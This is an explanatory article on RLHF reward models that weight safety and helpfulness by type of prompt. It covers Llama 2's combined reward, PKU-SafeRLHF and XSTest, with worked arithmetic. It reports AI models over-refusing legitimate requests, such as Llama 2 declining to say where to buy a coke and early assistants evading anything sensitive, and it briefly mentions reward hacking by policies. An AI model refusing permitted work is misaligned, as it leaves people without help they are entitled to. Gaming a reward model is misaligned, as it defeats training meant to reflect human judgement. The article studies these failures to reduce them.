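# Prompt-conditioned safety weighting in reward models

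## Why one fixed balance between safety and helpfulness fails

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train another model, usually a chatbot, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A good assistant has to be useful and avoid doing harm, and these aims differ enough that some developers give each response a separate safety score S and helpfulness score H, then combine them in a weighted sum. Prompt-conditioned safety weighting makes the weights depend on the prompt, so that safety counts for more when someone wants to get into a neighbour's wifi than when someone wants to sleep better.

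The alternative is to use one pair of weights for every prompt, which is simpler and which developers still do. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to explain why this can fail, though they rely on an assumption about how good the scores are.

### From preferences to a reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model.

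Each preference example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons for its open models of the same name. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, and chose the better one.

To get from choices to scores, researchers mostly rely on a formula from 1952 by Bradley and Terry. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets it out, the probability that annotators prefer response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is

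$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where r is the reward model's score. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so it does not ensure that a score of 0.7 means the same thing on different prompts.

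The policy then trains against the score, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the KL divergence D_KL measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they assign to responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty makes training more stable and reduces reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low scores from people.

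Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the two algorithms most used for this training, trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. It then makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the estimate and less likely if it falls short. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. The value model is often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), so PPO needs a lot of memory.

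Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Adding 5 points to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore has no effect on training, because the model learns only from the differences in reward between those responses.

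### Two aims in one reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early study at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons to train one assistant on both aims. For one set, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained on only one set did far worse than chance on the other. A reward model that has learned to prefer useful detail will prefer the wrong response when a prompt is meant to provoke bad behaviour.

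Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data helped, and larger models handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness part of the loss from 1 to 10, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. They suspected that the mixed reward model first sorts requests into reasonable and harmful ones and then scores accordingly, and that large models sort better. Touvron and colleagues gave much the same explanation a year later. They trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and switched between them partly by type of prompt.

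Early in the Anthropic project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had pushed too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably earns a very good score on a provocative prompt. The data also offered few better replies to imitate, because crowdworkers had been picking out the worst responses. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same company, attributed the problem more directly to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable query could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

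The tension persists in recent experiments. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness, and some on both. Of the cases that at least one single-purpose model got right, the mixed model also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. All the models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the 2022 results suggest that the tension affects small models most, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a large reward model.

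### Four types of prompt

Which response ought to win depends on the request.

| Type of prompt | Example | Should rank highest | Should rank lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: no apparent bearing on safety | How can I sleep better? | The most useful answer | A refusal, or an answer with no content |
| Borderline: legitimate, but looks unsafe | How do I kill a Python process? | A full answer | A refusal |
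| Dual-use: legitimate and harmful uses, where the detail decides | What strategies do car thieves use? | A broad overview of well-known methods | A detailed guide that a thief could follow |
| Harmful: no safe way to do as asked | Help me get into my neighbour's wifi | A refusal that gives the reason and offers something legitimate | Compliance |

The right-hand columns largely follow OpenAI's practice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training models to choose among a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal with alternatives. The car-theft example comes from that paper, which judges a broad overview acceptable. A flat refusal ranks in the middle for dual-use prompts because it is safe but less useful than the overview. It also ranks in the middle for harmful prompts, above compliance and below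 a refusal with an explanation. The boundaries between prompt types are not always clear, and OpenAI's own classifier tended to mark arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

Borderline prompts cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because of a misplaced safety concern. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it refused to say where to buy a can of coke.

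A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral had the opposite fault. It refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt reduced the unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. These models date from 2023, and a system prompt is not a reward weight, but it is similar to a fixed weight in that it sets one level of caution for every request.

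### The arithmetic of a fixed weight

Write the combined reward for response y to prompt x as

$$R(x,y) = w_s(x)\,S(x,y) + w_h(x)\,H(x,y)$$

The two weights are functions of the prompt x because they can change from one prompt to the next. Fixed weights don't need the x, since w_s and w_h are the same two numbers for every prompt in training. Only their ratio affects which response scores higher, so we can make them sum to 1 and call the safety weight w.

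On a harmful prompt, compliance might have helpfulness H = 0.9 and safety S = 0.4, while a refusal has H = 0.1 and S = 0.7. With a safety weight of w, compliance scores 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.5w, and the refusal scores 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.6w. The refusal scores higher when 1.1w > 0.8, so w must be above about 0.727.

For a borderline prompt, the answer might have H = 0.9 and S = 0.5, because an alarming word lowered its safety score, and the refusal might have H = 0.1 and S = 0.9. The answer's reward is then 0.9 − 0.4w, and the refusal's is 0.1 + 0.8w. The answer gets the higher reward when 1.2w < 0.8, so the safety weight w has to be below 0.667.

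No number is both above 0.727 and below 0.667. In the table, the winner of each pair is in bold.

| Safety weight | Harmful: compliance | Harmful: refusal | Borderline: answer | Borderline: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.75** | 0.28 | **0.78** | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | **0.55** | 0.52 | 0.62 | **0.66** |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | **0.58** | 0.58 | **0.74** |

A fixed safety weight of 0.3 rewards compliance with the harmful request, while a fixed weight of 0.8 rewards needless refusal of the borderline one. A compromise of 0.7 ranks the wrong response first on both prompts. If the weight can vary by prompt, using 0.8 for the harmful request and 0.3 for the borderline one ranks the right response first both times.

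The general rule is short. If refusing gains ΔS in safety and loses ΔH in helpfulness, both positive, the refusal wins when

$$w > \frac{\Delta H}{\Delta H + \Delta S}$$

A fixed weight therefore has to lie above this threshold for every harmful prompt in the training set and below it for every borderline one. No weight can do both if even one harmful prompt has a threshold as high as that of a borderline prompt, which is likely in a real training set with thousands of prompts.

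*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward with fixed weights for models that read images as well as text. The reward adds terms for safety, helpfulness and efficiency and subtracts one for over-refusal. When the weights on safety and over-refusal were nearly equal, the model swung between needless refusals and unsafe compliance. The remedy was to make the safety weight much larger, which amounts to deciding in advance that unsafe compliance is the worse error.

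A fixed weight can also work well enough. *TherapyGym* (2026) tested four weights for a single safety penalty in training therapy chatbots. At zero, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. At 0.2 and 1.0, the total reward often went negative early on and training became unstable. At 0.1, the chatbots kept their gains in therapeutic skill and violations stayed low. Therapy conversations are far more alike than the requests a general assistant receives, which probably made it easier for one weight to suit them all.

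A case study in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows how much the weight on harmlessness can change a reply. The paper's method weights harmlessness and helpfulness but uses no reward model. Given a sexually explicit request, a model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright, while one trained with a weight of 0.5 declined the explicit part and offered a tamer romantic scene. A developer might want the first reply to some requests and the second to others.

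### What a better safety score would change

The example works only because its safety scores are inaccurate. An answer about ending a Python process should have a safety score near 1, but it got 0.5. Refusing therefore appears to gain more safety on the borderline prompt (0.4) than on the harmful one (0.3), when it should gain less. The helpfulness gap is 0.8 for both prompts, so this reversal is the only reason no fixed weight works.

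Correcting that single score from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the answer win at any weight below 0.889, so a fixed weight of 0.8 works for both prompts. With ideal safety scores, 0 for harmful compliance and 1 for everything else, the refusal wins on the harmful prompt at any weight above 0.444, and the answer wins on the borderline prompt at any weight below 1. Conditioning the weight on the prompt therefore partly compensates for errors in the safety scores.

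Harmlessness-only reward models can prefer refusal almost regardless of the prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova's models ranked the right response first in 98.7% of XSTest pairs where refusal was correct, but in only 5.8% of pairs where answering was correct. Those models are small, but a developer who had to use one would do well to reduce its weight on borderline prompts.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pragma-VL* that the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness depends on context, so any static balance produces both over-caution and dangerous compliance. They may be right, but a fixed weight on an inaccurate safety score would produce the same two failures, so the failures alone don't prove their claim.

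Conditioning requires a person or a classifier to recognise the type of prompt, and a word that misleads the safety score can also mislead a classifier. Dual-use prompts are a more serious limitation. A broad overview of car theft and a usable guide to it answer the same question, so they receive the same weights. If the guide is more helpful, it can rank below the overview only if its safety score is lower. A larger safety weight magnifies the difference in safety scores, so it helps only when the safety score already distinguishes the two answers.

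## Training a safety score that puts unsafe responses lowest

A weight can only magnify differences already present in the safety score, so how developers train that score matters at least as much as how they weight it. They have to decide whether to train one reward model for both aims or a separate model for each, and whether to train on comparisons alone or also label individual responses as safe or unsafe.

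### One reward model or two

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on one aim or both, which allows a direct comparison. They started from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and used HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons, as training data.

In one of their tests, the reward model scores a refusal and an answer to the same XSTest prompt. The refusal should win on 154 of the prompts, and the answer should win on the other 250, which are borderline. These are the accuracies, averaged over the six language models:

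| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Neither kind of single-aim model distinguishes between the two sets of prompts. One nearly always ranks the refusal first and the other nearly always ranks the answer first, so each does well only on the set where its usual ranking is correct. Their average accuracy over both sets is barely above chance. The mixed models score lower on each set than the single-aim model suited to it, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as interference between the aims. Still, a mixed model is the better choice for a developer who can use only one model and has no way of sorting the prompts.

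A follow-up experiment supports the idea that the harmlessness-only models learned a habit of refusal. When the researchers set the neurons most active on harmlessness data to zero, accuracy rose by 27.1 points on the "should respond" prompts and fell by 27.5 points on the "should refuse" prompts. If those neurons had mainly recognised harmful requests, removing them should have lowered accuracy on the "should refuse" prompts without raising it so much on the "should respond" prompts.

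The same tendency may explain the paper's odd result on LLMBar, a test of instruction-following. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse response looks more helpful on the surface. Harmlessness-only models got 74.3% of one adversarial set right, against 23.5% for helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But the harmlessness-only models got only 17.8% right on an easy test that pairs GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of a much weaker model, so they may simply favour whichever response looks less helpful.

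Behavioural retention, the share of the specialists' correct judgements that the mixed models kept, varied widely between tests. It was 96% on one standard test of helpful answers and 87% on refusals of offensive requests, but only 43% on refusals of dangerous ones and about 24% on the hardest LLMBar pairs. This standard is demanding because it counts every case that either specialist judged correctly, as though someone always knew which one to trust.

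A developer with two specialists has to make that choice with a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. The table shows how good the classifier would need to be. If it sends a share q of the "should refuse" prompts to the harmlessness model and the rest to the helpfulness model, accuracy is 98.7q + 11.5(1 − q). That matches the mixed model's 86.1% when q is about 0.86. On the "should respond" prompts, the classifier needs to be right only 68% of the time. For the largest SmolLM2 model the figures are 98% and 70%, because its mixed version already refuses so reliably. (The sum assumes that the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the reward models' mistakes, which is generous, since an alarming word can fool both.)

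### Where the two aims collide

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. For each single-aim model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data. Of all the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness, about 50% were selected for both. The overlap was 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons from each layer.

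The mixed models depend heavily on these shared neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons that belonged to only one of the selections lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

Shared neurons are not necessarily a problem, since both aims require a model to understand the prompt. To test whether they were, the researchers used activation patching. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-aim model in turn into the mixed one and checked whether accuracy rose or fell. A case scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, against +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two single-aim models seem to use the same neurons for conflicting purposes. On helpfulness tasks the average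 was only −0.04, too close to zero to support a firm conclusion.

How far this carries over to large reward models is doubtful. The SmolLM2 results already change a good deal with size:

| Size of mixed model | Accuracy lost by mixing | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 6 points | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| 360 million | 4 points | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 1 point | 98.1% | 68.1% |

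The second column compares the mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs with the average of the two specialists. The loss in accuracy nearly disappears at 1.7 billion parameters, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022 with models up to 52 billion. The GPT-2 models show no such trend with size, so this study alone provides only weak evidence for it.

Accuracy on borderline prompts hardly improved with model size, possibly because of the data. Crowdworkers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour probably supplied few examples of alarming phrases that turn out to be innocent, and a larger model would need such examples too.

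### Llama 2's pair of models

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues described how Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2. Meta started each one as a copy of the chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Starting from the same network guards against the reward model knowing less than the chat model, in which case it might reward invented facts.

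For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe content and picked the safer of two responses. Meta's guidelines covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. A good response was to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then give further information if possible. Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, which sorts the pairs into three groups:

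| Preferred response | Other response | Share of safety data | Final safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people would also prefer the safer response. As a result, no remaining safety pair trained the model to rank an unsafe response above a safe one. Annotators were told to choose the safer response, so many of the discarded pairs probably contained a mistake in either the choice or the label. But the rule would also have removed any pair in which an annotator preferred a useful answer to an empty refusal and someone had wrongly marked the answer unsafe. Such pairs could have helped correct excessive caution.

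The safety model's overall accuracy on Meta's safety test was only 64.5%. That sounds poor for a model that is supposed to keep unsafe responses at the bottom, but most of the errors came from pairs in which both responses were on the same side of the line. Annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". Accuracy depended heavily on that rating:

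| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model did best on its own subject, but the helpfulness model was nearly as good as the safety model at scoring safety, while the safety model was poor at scoring helpfulness. The training data help explain this difference. The helpfulness model was also trained on a sample of Meta's safety comparisons. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up only 10% of the mixture.

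So neither model was a specialist in the strict sense of the later experiment on small models. Touvron and colleagues report no comparison with a single model trained on all the data for both aims, so their results cannot show how much Meta gained by having two.

The 10% of helpfulness data helped, especially on pairs in which both responses were safe, which make up nearly half the safety data. A curt refusal and a refusal with an explanation may be equally safe, so choosing between them requires some sense of which is more useful. Meta's tests do not show whether 10% is also enough to keep a safety model from ranking refusals first on borderline prompts, which the harmlessness-only models did.

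Meta also used the annotators' ratings to change the loss. The usual loss is small as soon as the preferred response scores clearly higher, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Meta subtracted a margin m from the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

In the larger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for a significantly better response, 2 for a better one, 1 for a slightly better one, and 0 for a near tie. Suppose the preferred response is significantly better and scores 2 points higher. Without the margin, the loss is 0.13, so training changes the scores little. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

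Meta tested the margin only on the helpfulness model. With the larger margin, accuracy on significantly better responses rose from 79.1% to 80.7% and average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%, but accuracy on near ties fell slightly. These gains are small, and the margin also pushed the scores towards the extremes and split them into two clusters. Touvron and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. In a weighted sum, stretching the helpfulness scores has the same effect as raising the weight on helpfulness.

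As the chat model improves, the reward model becomes less accurate because the new responses differ from those it was trained on. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using the latest chat models, before each new round of training.

The finished safety model still gave some debatable scores. In one example from the paper, a user asks how Ponzi schemes work and how people set them up. The reply explained the general pattern and ended with a warning that such schemes are illegal. It scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the standard OpenAI later applied to car theft, a general explanation like this might well be acceptable. The authors picked the example to show the two models giving conflicting scores, so it does not show how common such scores are.

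Average scores can hide the resulting over-refusal. In a separate experiment, Meta trained chat models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, but false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but were much more frequent on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

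### Why comparisons do not draw a line

If a developer wants to block every response below a certain safety score, ranking responses correctly is not enough. The same score has to separate safe from unsafe responses on every prompt, and training on pairs does not guarantee this.

Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Adding it to every score leaves the differences, and therefore the loss, unchanged:

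$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Here is a reward model that gets both of its pairs right:

| Prompt | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Help me get into my neighbour's wifi | 1 | −1 |
| How can I sleep better? | 5 | 3 |

The safe response scores 2 higher than the unsafe one in both pairs, so the loss is 0.13 for each pair and pairwise accuracy is 100%. But no single boundary separates the safe responses from the unsafe ones, because it would have to be above 3 to reject the unsafe advice about sleep and below 1 to accept the safe reply about wifi.

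Adding the same amount to the safety score of every response to a prompt does not change how a weighted sum ranks the responses, but it matters when a rule compares the safety score with a fixed cut-off, as Llama 2's combined reward does.

In practice the scores are less arbitrary than the algebra allows, because one network scores every prompt and would have to learn a different offset for each one to produce scores as wrong as those in the table. Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to rate individual responses on a seven-point scale and found that both models' average scores rose with the ratings. They concluded that a score learned from pairs can also serve as an absolute measure of quality.

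Training on pairs alone did not give Meta's safety model a reliable boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Only 73.0% of unsafe responses scored below 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. That share rose to 90.4% when Meta added an auxiliary safety loss, an extra training term for classifying responses as safe or unsafe. Average pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so a test of the ranking alone would have missed most of the improvement.

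The 90.4% is recall, the share of unsafe responses that the model catches. Lowering every score would also raise recall, but it would mark more safe responses as unsafe. Touvron and colleagues don't report precision alongside it, so some of the gain may have come from generally lower scores. The small rise in accuracy on all three groups of pairs suggests that the model also got a little better at judging safety.

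The purpose of the extra term is clearest in pairs where both responses are unsafe. Suppose two replies to the wifi request both comply, and one is vaguer. An annotator marks the vaguer one as safer, and the model learns to score it higher, but the comparison doesn't indicate that both replies are unacceptable. Likewise, a comparison between two safe responses doesn't indicate that both are acceptable. Together these two groups make up 82% of Meta's safety pairs. Only the remaining 18% have one safe and one unsafe response, and even those pairs show only that the boundary falls somewhere between two scores on one prompt.

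Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, describe adding classification terms to the pairwise loss. They train a cost that rises with harm, as in the Safe RLHF method, but the idea is easier to follow with the sign reversed so that a higher score S is safer. Let z be +1 for a response labelled safe and −1 for one labelled unsafe. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(S(x,y_c)-S(x,y_r)\big) - \log\sigma\big(z_c\,S(x,y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(z_r\,S(x,y_r)\big)$$

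The first term ranks the two responses, and the others push safe responses above zero and unsafe ones below it. If the two wifi replies score 3 and 1, the first term is 0.13 and the other two add 3.05 and 1.31, for a total of 4.49. Lowering both scores by 4, to −1 and −3, leaves the first term at 0.13 and cuts the total to 0.49. The vaguer reply still ranks higher, but both replies now score below zero, as unsafe responses should.

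Keeping the order among unsafe responses is useful because, early in training, a policy may produce only unsafe replies to some prompts, and giving them all the same score would provide no direction for improvement. But if the scores differ, a method such as GRPO, which compares each response with the average of its group, will make the least bad of these unsafe replies more likely. Labels alone do not prevent this, because training can reinforce a safe response only if the policy produces one.

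### Labelling safety and helpfulness separately

The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset supplies these labels. Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, collected 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and small models from the Llama family wrote the answers.

Annotators first check each question and answer, as a pair, against 19 categories of harm, from privacy violation to animal abuse. They mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so a refusal of a harmful request counts as safe. They also give each unsafe pair one of three severity levels. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm calls for professional or government intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe pairs are rated moderate.

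The annotators then compare two answers to the same question twice, once for safety and once for helpfulness. They judge helpfulness by how accurate and informative an answer is and how well it follows the instructions, whatever the request. In one example from the guidelines, about stealing corporate secrets, the more helpful answer gives the same information in fewer words. When they judge safety, the same qualities count against an answer to a dangerous question, since an accurate and complete reply can do more damage. Dual-use prompts need these separate judgments because extra detail raises the helpfulness score and lowers the safety score.

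Asking annotators about safety and helpfulness separately also helps with refusals. Under the guidelines, a refusal with an explanation counts as more helpful than a bare "Sorry, I can't help you", because it contains more information. A reward model trained on these helpfulness comparisons can learn to score the more helpful of two safe refusals higher. If annotators give only a single overall preference, they have to balance safety against helpfulness as they label, and nobody can easily change that balance afterwards.

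GPT-4 suggests a label with reasons, and a human annotator reviews it. Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because annotators see GPT-4's suggestion before they decide. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, so even a reward model that matched the labels exactly would often give a score that some careful reader would dispute.

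A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the labels told safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy and identified the severity level with 85% accuracy. They also used the labels to train a safety model, which seems to have learned a meaningful boundary. When people graded answers for safety, the model's zero point fell between the grades they considered unsafe and those they considered safe. The classification terms probably explain much of this result because they push the boundary towards zero directly, although the researchers present it as a success for a model trained on rankings.

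The team also trained three chat models with separate preferences and compared them with versions trained on a single overall preference. On helpfulness, the models trained with separate preferences beat their own starting points in 87.3% to 87.8% of comparisons, against 81.4% to 84.3% for those trained with a single preference. On harmlessness, the ranges were 86.5% to 94.0% and 86.1% to 88.6%. However, the models with separate preferences were trained with Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a constraint, while the others were trained with ordinary RLHF. The results therefore support the combination of separate labels and Safe RLHF more than the labels alone.

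DeepSeek later trained a safety reward model for R1 on individual responses labelled safe or unsafe, while Meta kept using pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's safety model, with 8 billion parameters, and a separate helpfulness model with 70 billion, both trained on pairwise preferences. Expert annotators made the safety comparisons by looking for violations in responses to adversarial prompts.

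Han and colleagues at Meta also added a third reward model, which predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart. They trained it on single responses labelled by whether they received a heart. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the data with a simple safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers left most of the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety model to counter the bias. Safety scores still fell somewhat when the heart model had a positive weight, so the correction was incomplete.

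The researchers set the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and the safety model scored only responses to adversarial ones, so the weights did not combine two scores for the same response. The researchers found it important to match the prompts to what each model had been trained to score. A safety model trained on attempts to provoke harm has had little training in recognizing a good answer to an ordinary question, such as one about sleep.

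## Switching between two scores by type of prompt

The simplest prompt-conditioned weights are 0 and 1. On a prompt labelled harmful, the safety score is the whole reward, and on every other prompt the helpfulness score is:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} S(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a harmful label}\\ H(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule ranks the responses correctly on both the harmful and the borderline prompt, which no fixed weight could do. The refusal beats compliance by 0.7 to 0.4 on the harmful prompt, and the answer beats the refusal by 0.9 to 0.1 on the borderline one. The Python answer's misleadingly low safety score doesn't affect the ranking, because the rule gives that score no weight.

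The developer no longer has to choose a weight, but the prompts have to be labeled correctly. Each score also has to be good enough on its own to rank the responses to its type of prompt.

### Llama 2's combined reward

Meta's version for Llama 2 switches on the prompt label but also checks the response. Touvron and colleagues computed the reward in four steps:

1. Tag the prompts in the dataset that might elicit unsafe responses.
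2. If the prompt has a tag, use the safety score.
3. If the prompt has no tag, use the safety score when it is below 0.15 and the helpfulness score otherwise.
4. Apply the logit function to the result, then whiten it.

In symbols:

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases} S(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a tag or } S(x,y)<0.15\\ H(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\tilde R_c = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

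Both reward models pass a raw number through the sigmoid function σ to get a score between 0 and 1. The logit recovers the raw number, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to its logit, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.54 adds only 0.16.

Whitening then shifts and rescales a set of these values, typically so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Touvron and colleagues found that this made training more stable and helped balance the reward against the KL penalty. They set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so the scale has to stay steady. Neither the logit nor whitening changes which response ranks higher, so they don't correct ranking errors in R_c.

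A tag on the prompt can change a response's score from positive to negative. The explanation of Ponzi schemes that scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety would get a logit of −1.32 if its prompt had a tag and 3.89 if it did not. The helpfulness score has no effect on tagged prompts, so a refusal with an explanation can outrank a curt one only if the safety model scores it higher.

### What a threshold of 0.15 catches

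On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low (recall). If the same recall held on untagged prompts, the other 45% of unsafe responses would earn their full helpfulness score.

A threshold of 0.5 would have raised recall to 90.4% but also caused more false alarms, and under this rule a false alarm takes away nearly all of a good answer's reward.

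The precision figure probably flatters the threshold on untagged prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer. In Meta's safety data as a whole, about 44% of responses were unsafe: both responses in 35% of the pairs and one response in another 18%. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged about 5% of the safe responses. Keeping that false-alarm rate and the recall of 0.55, the precision falls quickly as unsafe responses become less common:

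| Share of all responses that are unsafe | Share of flagged responses that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 44% | 89% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the safe responses in Meta's test set mostly answered prompts written to provoke unsafe responses. Safe answers to ordinary questions should trigger fewer false alarms. But for borderline prompts that Meta failed to tag, 5% could be about right or even too low.

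### One untagged prompt, worked through

Suppose an untagged prompt asks how to sleep better, and the policy produces three replies:

| Reply | S | H | Reward R_c | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a friend's leftover sleeping pills | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| Recommends the same pills in slightly softer words | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| "Everyone sleeps differently." | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −2.44 |

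The softer wording raises the safety score by 0.02 and the logit by 4.76. The advice is as unsafe as before, but it now ranks far above everything else. A reward model's scores are not accurate to 0.02, so near the threshold the reward depends largely on chance.

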